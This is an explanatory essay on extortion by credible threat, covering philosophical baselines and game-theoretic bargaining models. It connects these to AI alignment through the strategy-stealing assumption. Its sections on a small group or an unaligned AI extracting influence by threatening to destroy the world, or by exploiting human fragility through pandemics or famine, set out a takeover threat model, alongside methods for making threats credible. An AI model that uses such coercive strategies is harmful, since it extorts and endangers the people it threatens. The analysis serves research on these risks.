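# Extortion by credible threat as a way to gain influence without destroying anything

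## How can a threat shift influence if it is never carried out?

Extortion is the use of a threat to get something that the target would not otherwise hand over. Kidnappers, protection rackets, criminals who lock a company's files, and states that demand territory under threat of attack all do it. Philosophers have mostly asked when such a threat wrongs its target, while game theorists have mostly asked when it works. A newer body of writing, much of it about advanced AI, asks whether groups that are willing to threaten destruction end up with more of everything in the long run than groups that are not.

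A threat might shift influence without destroying anything, because a threatener whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out. When a victim pays a ransom, the hostage goes home or the files are unlocked, and the threatener keeps what the victim handed over.

In a threat, the threatener announces that it will harm the target, at some loss to itself, unless the target complies. Execution means carrying out the harm after the target refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* distinguishes "I'm going to kill you", which asks for nothing, from "If you touch that, I'll slug you", which ties the harm to what the listener does. Someone who announces harm unconditionally gains little without following through, and the announcement may just help the listener prepare. Adding a condition lets the speaker use the capacity for harm to extract benefits.

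### Alice's button

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob owns, but pressing it costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from Bob and says she will press the button if he refuses.

| What happens | Alice has | Bob has | Total | Alice's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 50% |
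| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 | 55% |
| Bob refuses, Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 50% |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 | 100% of what remains |

If Bob pays, Alice's share rises from 50% to 55% and every dollar still exists.

A few variables make it easier to discuss other cases. D is the damage to the target if the threatener executes the threat ($10,000 in the example), k is the threatener's cost of executing it ($500), and m is the sum demanded ($1,000). The cost of preparing the threat, c, is zero in the example because Baumann gives Alice the button, but a real threatener has to build the missile or write the malware. Bob's estimate of the chance that Alice presses the button if he refuses is p, and the chance that he pays is q.

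A group's share of influence is the fraction it holds of all resources and of the power they give over the future. The last row of the table shows why shares alone can mislead. If Alice presses the button, she ends up with everything that is left but is $500 poorer than when she started. If she cared only about being ahead of Bob, she would press it without asking for anything. She is making a threat rather than planning a conquest because she would rather not press it.

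In Baumann's example, Bob could also have a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, her cost of execution k rises from $500 to $2,500, and the damage D to Bob grows by $1,000. A restrained group is one that will not threaten destruction, whether because of principle, the law or having too much to lose. If Bob is restrained, he can't take $1,000 from Alice by her method, and he can't make her method more expensive for her. Baumann suggests that retaliation, for instance through the courts, may be one of the main reasons why extortion is somewhat rare in ordinary life. A working state's threats in effect protect the restrained people who live under it, but groups with no court above them lack this protection.

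### Warnings, trade and deterrence

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) reserves the word "threat" for an announcement that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the moment comes. A homeowner who tells a trespasser "I'll shoot" is making a threat in most cases, because he would much rather not shoot. Many things that people call threats don't fit this definition. "I'll call the police" is a warning, because the homeowner would want to call them anyway, and it gives the trespasser true information about what the homeowner has reason to do.

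How large the cost to the threatener may be is a matter of some disagreement. Schelling insists that a threat need not hurt the target more than the threatener. His example is a man who threatens to blow his brains out over someone's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. If the other person believes that the man has arranged to have no choice, the toast changes hands. Baumann, on the other hand, expects extortion to work well only when execution hurts the target much more than the threatener. The two positions are closer than they look, since Schelling assumes that the threatener is committed and that nobody makes a mistake. He grants that once a target might fail to heed a fully committed threat, the threatener has to count what execution would cost. (Why anyone believes a costly threat in the first place is a separate problem.)

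Refusing to trade is harder to separate from extortion, because the two have the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that a robber or a pharmaceutical company could equally well propose "your money or your life". Baumann notes that the payoffs match too. Once Alice has her button, she and Bob both do better by agreeing on a payment than if she presses it, just as a buyer and a seller both do better by agreeing on a price. But Bob would be better off if he had never met Alice, while a customer who turns down a holiday package is no worse off than before the salesman called. Paying an extortionist also attracts more extortionists, whereas trading successfully attracts more people who want to trade.

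Deterrent threats aim to keep the target from starting something. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make the target do something, as extortion does. Someone who wants to deter can lay a minefield and wait, preferably forever, whereas someone who wants to compel has to set a deadline, say how much is enough, and often start the harm before the target believes the threat. The threatener also has to assure the target credibly that complying will prevent the harm. "One more step and I shoot" gives the listener a choice only if stopping prevents the shot. In deterrence, the target sees this assurance confirmed each day that it holds back and is left unharmed. An extortionist has to persuade the target that payment will end the matter, and Schelling remarks that ordinary blackmailers find this troublesome.

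Successful deterrence leaves each side's share of influence unchanged, but it isn't necessarily innocent, because the threat can protect an earlier grab. In June 1945, French forces under de Gaulle occupied a province in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman replied that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies, and Schelling reports that Truman's threat worked.

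### Worse off compared with what?

Whether Truman threatened the French or just stopped giving them things depends on the baseline, the situation used to judge whether they would be worse off. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maximilian Kiener traces the modern debate to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick, who distinguished a statistical baseline (what normally happens) from a moral one (what ought to happen). The two baselines are the same for a mugging, since people normally aren't shot for keeping their wallets, and they ought not to be.

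In Nozick's best-known case, the statistical and moral baselines differ. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, because the slave can only gain, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, because nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, here the moral one, which makes it a threat.

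But preferences are an unreliable baseline. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of a later theory that relies on them, customers would also prefer free electricity, yet a utility company that cuts off non-payers is not obviously coercing anyone. Alan Wertheimer based the baseline on rights instead: a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. This handles the slave and the utility company. It works less well when a rescuer demands an exorbitant fee to save a drowning swimmer, because if refusing an easy rescue violates no right, the rescuer has made no threat. David Zimmerman asked what the speaker did to cause the situation. An employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island may be making an ordinary offer, but if he has also been stopping her from building a boat, Zimmerman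 counts the offer as coercive.

Baumann suggests a non-moral baseline, which is what the speaker would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. Alice, left to herself, would not spend $500 to ruin Bob, so her proposal is a threat. Stopping the shipments saved the United States money, so on this test Truman probably withdrew a favour. The test works better than the statistical baseline when the threatener is patient. A gang that burns down one shop a month can make arson normal and then "offer" to stop, but if arson costs the gang money and brings in nothing except payments from frightened shopkeepers, the offer is still extortion.

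The self-interest test gives odd results in other cases. If the slave owner enjoys the beatings, the test implies that he is selling his restraint, which seems plainly wrong. Baumann also admits that a law punishing people who fail to help in an emergency is technically extortion, although nearly everyone gains from living under it. The test is therefore a poor guide to who has wronged whom, but it is a better guide to how influence shifts, because it identifies harm that the threatener would inflict only for what the threat can gain. All these baselines usually give the same result in the cases that matter most for influence, such as ransom or a demand backed by weapons.

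### Why the larger group cannot copy the method

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) gave an idea its usual name among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning resources that their holder can later use however seems best. If this held even against a small group willing to make threats, restrained groups that started with 99% of all resources would end with roughly 99%, because whatever worked for the small group would work for them too. In the comments, Christiano described the assumption as something one would assume for the purpose of an argument, while Wei Dai thought it worked more like a goal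 to achieve.

The mathematical support comes from a theorem by Jessica Taylor. In the game it covers, several players each pick an action and receive a share of the total. Shares are never negative and always sum to one. The game is symmetric, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. The outcome may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows. Taylor's Theorem 2 states that, for any whole number N above one, a coalition of at least (N−1)/N of the players that knows the other players' policies can secure at least (N−1)/N of the total in expectation, whatever the unknown fact is.

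The proof is short. Treat everyone outside the large coalition as one small coalition.

1. Divide the large coalition into N−1 teams, each the size of the small coalition. Any players left over can do as they like.
2. Let each team choose its actions independently, using the same probabilities as the small coalition.
3. By symmetry, each team and the small coalition have the same expected share.
4. That makes N equal shares which together come to at most one, so the small coalition expects at most 1/N. The rest goes to the large coalition.

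When 99 players face one, each of the 99 copies the loner, so the loner can expect no more than 1%. The large coalition doesn't need to be better organised than the small one, because its teams act separately. But Taylor herself noted that in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on one's position, so it isn't obvious what copying someone's action would mean.

The requirement that shares sum to one is a problem for modeling extortion, because it means that whatever Bob loses, somebody else gains. Alice's button reduces the total from $20,000 to $9,500, and shares that always sum to one cannot express that loss. If shares are rescaled to count only what remains, pressing the button becomes Alice's best outcome, although it leaves her poorer. If shares can instead sum to less than one when resources are destroyed, half of the proof still holds. Copying still stops the small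 coalition from getting ahead of any one team, but the large coalition loses its guarantee, because everyone's shares could be equal but zero.

Christiano describes a group with 1% of the world's influence that threatens to destroy the world unless the other side, which holds 99%, agrees to split influence evenly. Simple bargaining theory suggests an even split when both sides lose everything if talks fail. If the larger side gives in, the small group's share rises from 1% to 50% and the world is intact. The larger side can't copy this, because an even split would leave it with 49 percentage points less than it already has. The most it could demand is the remaining 1%, and to get that it would have to risk its own 99% against people with very little to lose.

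Christiano also points out that humans are fragile. People need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI system may need none of these. An unaligned AI could therefore use a pandemic or a famine against people who have no equivalent weapon. The 99-to-1 case doesn't depend on this, since it could arise between two groups of humans who were equally easy to kill. Fragility further strengthens the threatener's position because it allows a large D at a small k.

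It is unclear how much this matters, and Christiano had no strong view of how severe the problem is. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that threats might be quite hard to prevent and that, if nobody prevents them, the future could easily lose much of its value or end up worse than nothing. Part of that worry is about threats that are carried out. If every target gave in promptly, the world would avoid those losses, but influence would still move towards whoever was most willing to threaten.

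## How much can a threat extract?

Alice demanded $1,000 from Bob, but Baumann chose that figure only for illustration. Any payment between zero and the $10,000 Bob stands to lose would leave both of them better off than if Alice pressed the button. Picking one amount requires a theory of bargaining.

### Nash's two models

The standard theory comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) by the mathematician John Nash. It considers two people who can both gain from cooperating but have to agree on how to do it. Their disagreement point is what each gets if bargaining fails. Nash assumed that they never settle for a deal when another would be better for both, that they gain equally when their positions are symmetric, and that their choice stays the same if deals they would not have chosen are removed or if either person's utility is rescaled. The only rule that satisfies these conditions is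 to choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. The product of their gains, 60, is the highest they can reach. If the units were dollars and they could use money, they would give each item to whoever valued it more, for a total gain of $18, and a cash payment would then leave each of them $9 ahead.

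This theory covers trade but not extortion, because Nash assumed that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends it to situations involving threats. Each side first commits to a threat, which it must carry out if talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, from which the sides then bargain.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give the result for cases in which the sides can transfer money. Let s be the largest total that the two sides can reach together, and let x and y be what the first and second side would have if talks failed and both threats were executed. A deal gains them s − x − y, which they split equally. The first side therefore ends up with

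x + (s − x − y)/2 = s/2 + (x − y)/2,

and the second with s/2 − (x − y)/2. Each gets half of the total, plus or minus half the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. A side choosing its threat should therefore ignore how bad a breakdown would be for itself in absolute terms, and look only at how it would compare with the other side.

### When only one side threatens

Suppose Alice starts with a and Bob with b, and they have nothing to gain from each other except the avoidance of harm. If talks fail, Alice executes her threat and has a − k, while Bob has b − D. The total they can keep by agreeing is a + b. Putting these into Nash's formula gives Alice

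(a + b)/2 + [(a − k) − (b − D)]/2 = a + (D − k)/2.

So Bob pays (D − k)/2. Carrying out the threat would destroy D + k in total, and a deal saves all of it. Alice's half of that saving is (D + k)/2, which includes the k she would have lost, so Bob's payment makes up the remaining (D − k)/2.

In Baumann's example, the payment is ($10,000 − $500)/2 = $4,750, nearly five times what Alice asked for. She would end up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250, so her share would rise from 50% to almost 74%.

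In Christiano's 99-to-1 example, D is 99 percentage points and k is 1, because the small group would destroy itself too. The transfer is therefore 49 points, which produces the even split. A group with 0.1% could extract 49.9 points with the same weapon. Under Nash's assumptions, the power of a group's weapon limits what it can extract much more than its size does. If the 1% group could destroy only a tenth of what the others hold, and would still lose everything it had, D would be 9.9 and the transfer would be 4.45 points.

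Under Nash's solution, every extra dollar that carrying out a threat would cost the threatener lowers the payment by 50 cents. Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate this with a game in which the first player would get 1 and the second 5 if each pursued its own interests, but the first player can instead reduce both payoffs to zero. Nash's solution gives them 3 each, so the second player pays the first 2. If carrying out the threat would lower the first player's payoff by one more unit, the payment falls to 1.5. Lloyd Shapley's older measure gives the first player 3.5 in both versions of the game, because it lets a player count one action as protection for itself and a different action as punishment for the other side. Shapley himself recognized as a problem that his measure treats a threat that hurts both sides like one that hurts only its target.

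If k is larger than D, the formula turns negative and the threatener does better by making no threat. This is close to Baumann's view that carrying out the threat has to hurt the target much more than the threatener. In Schelling's example, a man threatens to blow his brains out on someone's new suit unless he gets a slice of toast. He would get nothing under this formula, because he has far more to gain from a deal than the suit's owner does. He gets the toast in Schelling's version because he makes one final demand, which the owner can only accept or refuse.

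The factor of one half comes from Nash's assumption that the two sides bargain equally well. He supported it with a game in which both sides simultaneously name a final demand, and get only their disagreement payoffs if the demands exceed the total available. Any division of the total is an equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing only its own demand. Nash then made the sides slightly unsure of how much there was to divide. Each raises its demand until another dollar is no longer worth the added risk of losing its whole gain. Because an extra dollar adds the same risk whoever asks for it, they stop at equal gains. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, point out that models in which only one side makes offers give that side all the bargaining power. If Alice could make a final demand that Bob had no chance to answer, she could ask for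 $9,999.

The formula also assumes that Bob minds losing his last dollar no more than his first. Suppose instead that his utility is the square root of his wealth, a common way to model someone who is afraid of losing everything. Maximising the product of gains then takes $6,500 from him instead of $4,750. If the 99% had such preferences about influence and the 1% did not, the 1% would get about two thirds of the total instead of half.

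### When the target can threaten back

Now let Bob answer with a threat of his own, which would do damage D′ to Alice at a cost k′ to himself. If talks fail, both threats go ahead, leaving Alice with a − k − D′ and Bob with b − D − k′. The same steps as before give a payment from Bob of

[(D − k) − (D′ − k′)]/2.

A target that could threaten back but refuses to do so therefore pays (D′ − k′)/2 more than it needs to. This is the price of restraint. Bob's own button in Baumann's example (D′ = $2,000, k′ = $1,000) brings the payment down from $4,750 to $4,250, so restraint would cost Bob $500. (This lets Bob fall $1,000 into debt, because Alice's button has already taken everything he owns. If he can't go below zero, his own button costs him nothing by then, and having it saves him $1,000.)

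The damage D′ can't exceed what the threatener would still have after carrying out its threat. The table shows three cases, in percentage points of total influence. In each, the threatener can destroy everything the target has, so the target would have nothing left to lose by striking back, and k′ is zero.

| Case | D | k | Transfer from a restrained target | D′ | Transfer if the target threatens back | Price of restraint |
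|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups with 50% each; execution costs the threatener 5 points | 50 | 5 | 22.5 | 45 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 1% against 99%; execution costs the threatener nothing | 99 | 0 | 49.5 | 1 | 49 | 0.5 |
| 1% against 99%; execution destroys the threatener too | 99 | 1 | 49 | 0 | 49 | 0 |

Refusing to make threats loses a side a great deal of influence against an equal, but almost none against a tiny group. It loses none at all if that group is ready to lose everything, because no counter-threat could make a breakdown worse for the group. By this algebra, the 99% lose half of all influence because they are vulnerable, and would lose it even if they were willing to threaten. They could reduce the transfer only by making D smaller, and each point of damage they ruled out would reduce it by half a point.

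### The CoCo value

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai found a general form of this calculation in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011). Their cooperative-competitive, or CoCo, value applies to any game between two sides who can make binding agreements and pay each other. It splits each pair of payoffs into two parts. Half the difference between the payoffs goes into a competitive game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Half the sum goes into a cooperative game, in which both sides always get the same. A side's value is the most it can guarantee itself in the competitive game plus the best outcome of the cooperative one.

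| Alice's action | Alice has | Bob has | Half the difference | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Press the button | $9,500 | $0 | $4,750 | $4,750 |

Bob has no action to choose here, so Alice takes the larger number from each of the last two columns. That gives her $4,750 + $10,000 = $14,750, as before, and the competitive part equals the payment she extracts.

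The CoCo value, which gives Alice $4,750 for owning a button, divides the gains fairly sensibly in the Kalais' own example, where nothing looks like extortion. Two hot-dog vendors can each set up at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. The first makes $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without a deal, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn more in total if the first had the beach to himself, for $600, and the second went to the airport, for $80. The CoCo value is $440 for the first vendor and $240 for the second, so the first pays the second $160 to stay away. Each vendor's "threat" is to go to the beach, which he would have done anyway.

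Kalai and Kalai show that the CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies five conditions. First, the two sides maximise their total payoff. Second, a side whose payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome gets the higher value. Third, adding a fixed sum to one side's payoffs raises its value by the same sum. Fourth, adding an action that only mixes existing ones doesn't change either side's value. Fifth, giving a side another action never lowers its value.

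In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor blames the last of these for making extortion profitable. Under the CoCo value, if an option costs its owner nothing and the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the option is worth $500 to its owner. Everyone therefore has reason to invent nastier weapons purely to influence negotiations. With the preparation cost c included, Alice's profit is (D − k)/2 − c, so she gains from a bigger weapon as long as each extra dollar of damage costs her less than 50 cents to prepare.

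Diffractor gives a counterexample to this harmless-sounding condition from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If his car had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that he sometimes swerve. Similarly, Bob might be willing to pay a lot if Alice's button were going to go off by itself, but that doesn't mean he should pay when she could leave it alone. One commenter replied that an agent free to choose its whole policy in advance could choose to drive straight if bargaining broke down, so the reasoning behind the CoCo value need not rest on anything absurd.

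The amount also depends on how many targets there are. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) extends the method to many players. In one example, a regulator can block the output of many people. The two-party formula would give the regulator half of the output if those people bargained as a single bloc, but the regulator gets about a quarter when they are separate players. The share is smaller because the method averages over all the alliances that could form, and in about half of them most of the producers are on the regulator's side, so blocking output would mainly hurt the regulator's own allies.

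The threatener's losses from carrying out a threat also reduce its take more when there are many targets. If the regulator expects a punishment worth half the output it blocks, its take falls from 25% of output to about 6%. In the two-party formula, setting k to half of D only halves the payment.

### What if nothing binds the threatener?

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein warn that Nash's conclusions are meaningful only if the threats are binding conditional commitments. Schelling had given many examples of how hard such commitments are to make. Pressing the button after Bob refused would cost Alice $500, but Nash's model assumes that she would do it.

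Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers drops this assumption. One side proposes a division, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer after a delay. Delay reduces the value of what they are dividing, and neither side is bound by what it said earlier. Each side must act in its own interest at every point in the talks, including points they never reach. If each round of delay reduces the value by 10%, the side that proposes first gets about 53% and the other about 47%. As the delays get shorter, the division approaches an even split.

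Bargainers often have an alternative to making a deal. Suppose two people are dividing $100 with negligible delays, and one of them could leave and earn $30 elsewhere. If the $30 is treated as that person's disagreement payoff, Nash's solution gives them $65. In the alternating-offers model they get $50, because the other person knows they wouldn't give up $50 to take $30. If they could earn $60 elsewhere, they would get $60. The outside option principle says that an alternative affects the deal only if it is worth more than the person would otherwise get, and then it only sets a minimum. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, found that this prediction performed well compared with the usual practice of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs.

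Pressing the button is a bad outside option for Alice because it leaves her $500 poorer than going home. On this principle she extracts nothing, however large D is. Bob can wait because he keeps his $10,000 during the talks. If pressing the button earned Alice $500, Bob would have to pay her at least that much, but she would then be giving what Schelling calls a warning.

The principle depends on the order of moves. In the standard version, someone can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve it. Avner Shaked studied a version in which people can also leave right after the other side refuses their offer, as when traders make quick deals over the phone. This lets them present an offer as final. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that this version has some equilibria in which the other side believes the threat to leave and others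 in which it doesn't.

Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, found a similarly wide range of possible outcomes in a model with one seller and two buyers. If the better buyer values the good at $100 and the other at $30, the principle predicts a price of about $50. This holds if strategies ignore the history of the talks. Without that restriction, any price from $50 to $100 is possible, and costly delays can occur. They recover the principle with milder restrictions, such as requiring that the seller never approach a buyer hoping the negotiation will fail.

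Nash's result also has some support in long relationships. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) applied his reasoning to pairs who interact indefinitely and can sign contracts. They argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off game. Their setting doesn't cover Alice and Bob, who meet once over a single button.

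### Doing damage during the talks

Threats can regain some force without any commitment if the threatener can do harm while the bargaining is still going on. In *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2007) give the example of a union that neglects its employer's machines, ruling out the deals management would like best, while management slowly switches to technology that rules out the deals the union prefers. In their model, the two sides take turns, and on each turn a side may delete a small part of the set of possible deals and then propose one of those that remain.

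Each side threatens to delete the outcomes that the other likes most. If both carried out their threats, one remaining deal would eventually be the best available for both. Both can work out that deal in advance, so they agree on it immediately and destroy nothing. When they are dividing money, the result implies that their shares are proportional to their destructive power, so a side that can delete three times as much per turn as the other gets three quarters of the gain.

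A side that refuses to destroy anything would get none of the gain, so it appears to lose much more by its restraint than it would in Nash's model. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that destruction does not directly hurt the destroyer and that it cannot push anyone below the disagreement point. The second assumption means the sides are fighting only over what a deal would add. Nash's threats instead change the disagreement point and leave the possible deals alone. Dasgupta and Maskin also expect that some destruction would take place if the sides were unsure of each other's power.

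Manzini (1999), in *Strategic Bargaining with Destructive Power*, studied a case closer to extortion, in which only one side can do damage and the damage hurts both. A union and a firm make alternating offers about how to divide profits. Whenever the firm rejects an offer, the union can permanently destroy part of the profits. If strategies depend only on how much is left, there are two equilibria. In one, the union never does damage and the division is the same as in Rubinstein's model. In the other, the union would do damage after every refusal, so the firm gives in at once. If each round of delay reduces the value of the profits by 10%, the union gets about 53% in the first equilibrium and as much as 90% in the second, where it is ready to destroy about 42% of the remaining profits after each refusal.

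The union is willing to do the damage because, if it held back, the firm would expect no further damage and the talks would revert to the less favourable equilibrium. This works only if each act of damage is no larger than the discounted sum of the later ones. There must also never be a last act, because the union would have no reason to carry it out. The firm would therefore ignore that threat, then the one before it, and so on back to the start.

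Manzini relates this to models in which bargainers can "burn money", which Avery and Zemsky analyzed in general form in 1994. These models usually allow a range of outcomes, and Manzini's does too once strategies can depend on the history of the talks. The ability to do damage makes a large payment possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the payment depends heavily on what each side expects the other to do after a refusal.

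A gang that can wreck one shop at a time has something like the union's power. Alice does not, because pressing her button destroys everything Bob owns at once and leaves her nothing to threaten him with. The same is true of the 1% group that would destroy the world. Either can extract the sums that Nash's formula gives only if the target believes they would carry out their threat, even though doing so could bring them no further payment.

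## Why would anyone believe a threat that is costly to carry out?

Suppose Bob refuses to pay. Alice will have $9,500 if she presses her button and $10,000 if she doesn't, so if she cares only about money, she won't press it. Bob can foresee this, so he would refuse, and Alice, foreseeing his refusal, never makes the threat. Game theorists call this reasoning from the last move back to the first backward induction. It implies that a one-off threat fails whenever k is above zero. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reach the same conclusion for any threat that can be carried out only once and would leave the threatener worse off if carried out.

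Real victims do give in to such threats, so some step in this reasoning must often fail. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a reprint of a March 1959 lecture, describes four ways to make an implausible threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably to carrying out the threat, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, make the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. Ellsberg's example of the last is Hitler, who he says really was irrational.

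### Binding oneself

Alice can make her threat credible by binding herself, so that she has no choice left to make if Bob refuses. For example, she could wire the button to a timer that triggers it at noon unless Bob's money has arrived. She could also use a forfeit, which lets her back down but makes that more expensive than pressing the button. For example, she could sign a contract to pay a stranger $600 if Bob refuses and she doesn't press. Backing down would then cost her $600, while pressing would cost only $500.

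Bob has to know about these arrangements and believe that Alice can't undo them. The contract is weak because the stranger gets nothing if Alice presses the button. Once Bob has refused, she and the stranger would both do better if she paid the stranger, say, $250 to cancel the contract. If Bob expects them to do that, the forfeit won't make Alice's threat credible.

Another method Baumann mentions is carrying out part of the threat first, though Alice can't do that with her single button. He points out that commitment is hard to demonstrate when the threatener could only do the harm long after the dispute is over.

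### How likely does execution have to look?

Bob doesn't need to be sure that Alice would press the button. Paying costs him m, while refusing costs him D with probability p, so if he cares only about expected wealth, he should pay whenever p is greater than m/D. For a demand of $1,000 against a loss of $10,000, the threshold is 10%. Theorists of nuclear crises call this threshold the target's critical risk, an idea associated with Ellsberg. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* later gave the idea a firmer basis in a model of a nuclear crisis with incomplete information.

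The threshold rises with the demand. Bob should pay the $4,750 that Nash's formula gives Alice only if he thinks the chance that she carries out the threat is above 47.5%, and he should meet a final demand for $9,999 only if he is nearly certain she will. A threatener whose threat has credibility p can therefore extract at most pD. Fear of ruin lowers the threshold. If Bob's utility is the square root of his wealth, he should pay $1,000 once p passes about 5%.

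In Christiano's 99-to-1 example, the larger side would lose 49 points by agreeing to an even split and 99 if the small group destroyed the world, so it should agree only if it thinks the chance that the group will carry out the threat is above 49.5%. If the group asked for only one point, which would double its share, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. The larger side therefore has reason to agree to a small demand even if it is fairly confident the group is bluffing.

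Hearing the threat can itself raise p. InvestSMART, in a popular account of Ellsberg's lecture, remarks that a grandmother who walks into a bank and tries to extort money has already shown that she is a little unusual. The behavior of most grandmothers is then no longer a good guide for the cashier to what she would do.

### Leaving something to chance

Committing fully to a threat is dangerous if the target might refuse anyway, either because it missed the message or on principle. Schelling's solution was for the threatener to commit to a risk of carrying out the threat. In *Randomization of threats and promises*, Schelling (1959) notes that people in games of pure conflict randomise to keep an opponent from predicting what they will do. A threatener instead wants the target to know the odds, and uses them to reduce a threat that would otherwise be too large.

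If Bob pays with probability q, and Alice is committed to pressing with probability p when he refuses, her expected gain is

qm − (1 − q)pk.

Any p above Bob's critical risk has the same effect on him if he reasons this way, so Alice should choose a p just above it. If there is a 10% chance that he refuses regardless, her expected gain is $850 if a press is certain to follow a refusal and about $895 if the chance of a press is 11%. The difference is small because k is only $500. For a government whose own cities are at risk, the difference could determine whether the threat is worth making.

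But Alice still has to take the risk after a refusal, and she would rather not do that either. In Schelling's account of brinkmanship, the danger comes from situations that nobody fully controls, such as forces on alert, ships at close quarters and officers acting on bad information. Once a leader enters such a situation, war can start without the leader later deciding to start it. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, treat the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as brinkmanship of this kind, a game of chicken that both sides play over time.

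### Reputation

A threatener with many targets might carry out one threat so that the next target gives in. Baumann suggests that mafias gain respect and school bullies gain status this way. However, he expects that in most settings a reputation for ruthlessness does the threatener more harm than good, partly because it drives away people who would otherwise trade with them.

Backward induction seems to rule this out too, if everyone knows how many targets there are. Alice would not press against the last target, because she would have no reputation left to protect. The last target therefore refuses whatever happened earlier, so pressing against the second-to-last target achieves nothing, and so on back to the first. Reinhard Selten made this argument in 1978 about a chain store that could start a price war against each new local competitor. He called it a paradox because the logic seemed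 sound, but he still expected a sensible store to fight.

Two papers from 1982 resolved it: *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Both add a small doubt about what the store is like. Kreps and Wilson's version applies directly to extortion. Suppose Alice has a separate button for each of several Bobs, and they all think there is a 2% chance that she enjoys punishing refusals.

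With one Bob left, his 2% suspicion that Alice is ruthless is below the critical risk of 10%, so he refuses and an ordinary Alice gives up. With two left, an ordinary Alice has a reason to press if the first refuses, because it might convince the second that she is ruthless. If she pressed every time, the second Bob would learn nothing from it. In equilibrium she presses just often enough that seeing a press raises his suspicion from 2% to 10%. This requires the overall chance of a press after the first refusal to be 20%, since 2% is a tenth of 20%. That is above the first Bob's critical risk, so he pays.

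The last Bob pays only if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice is someone who carries out her threats whatever the cost. This threshold is ten times lower for each Bob before him, so the second-to-last pays above 1% and the third-to-last above 0.1%. With a hundred Bobs, almost any suspicion that she is such a person is enough to make all but the last few pay, and she rarely has to carry out a threat.

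Building a reputation this way requires that later targets find out what happened to earlier ones, and that the next payments are worth more to Alice than the $500 cost of a press. Gangs and pirates can meet these conditions. A group that threatens to destroy the world can't, because carrying out the threat would leave no later targets. It might build a reputation with smaller threats first, but its targets would have to guess whether someone who burns a warehouse would also destroy the world.

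### Threateners who don't mind the destruction

If Alice would enjoy ruining Bob, k is negative and he can easily believe her threat, but she has no obvious reason to spare him once he has paid. Shavell and Spier also analyse this case, assuming that the threatener can't commit to carrying out the threat or to holding back.

Suppose pressing the button is worth $500 to Alice. If both know which round of payments will be the last, she will press after collecting that payment, so Bob won't make it. With no last payment to wait for, she will press after the one before it, so Bob won't make that one either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. She presses at once and Bob pays nothing. If the relationship has no fixed end, Bob can keep her from pressing with a stream of payments. If each year's delay reduces the value of money by 10%, about $56 a year is enough, because the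 payments still to come are worth more to her than $500.

So the prospect of repeated demands helps a threatener who would gain from carrying out a single-use threat. Schelling defines a threat of that kind as a warning. The prospect doesn't help the original Alice, who would lose $500 by carrying out her threat.

The ideal extortionist would be content to leave people alone if they pay and glad to hurt them if they refuse. Someone with nothing to lose comes close to this, because k, their loss from carrying out the threat, is near zero, so even a slight wish for revenge is enough to make them want to carry it out.

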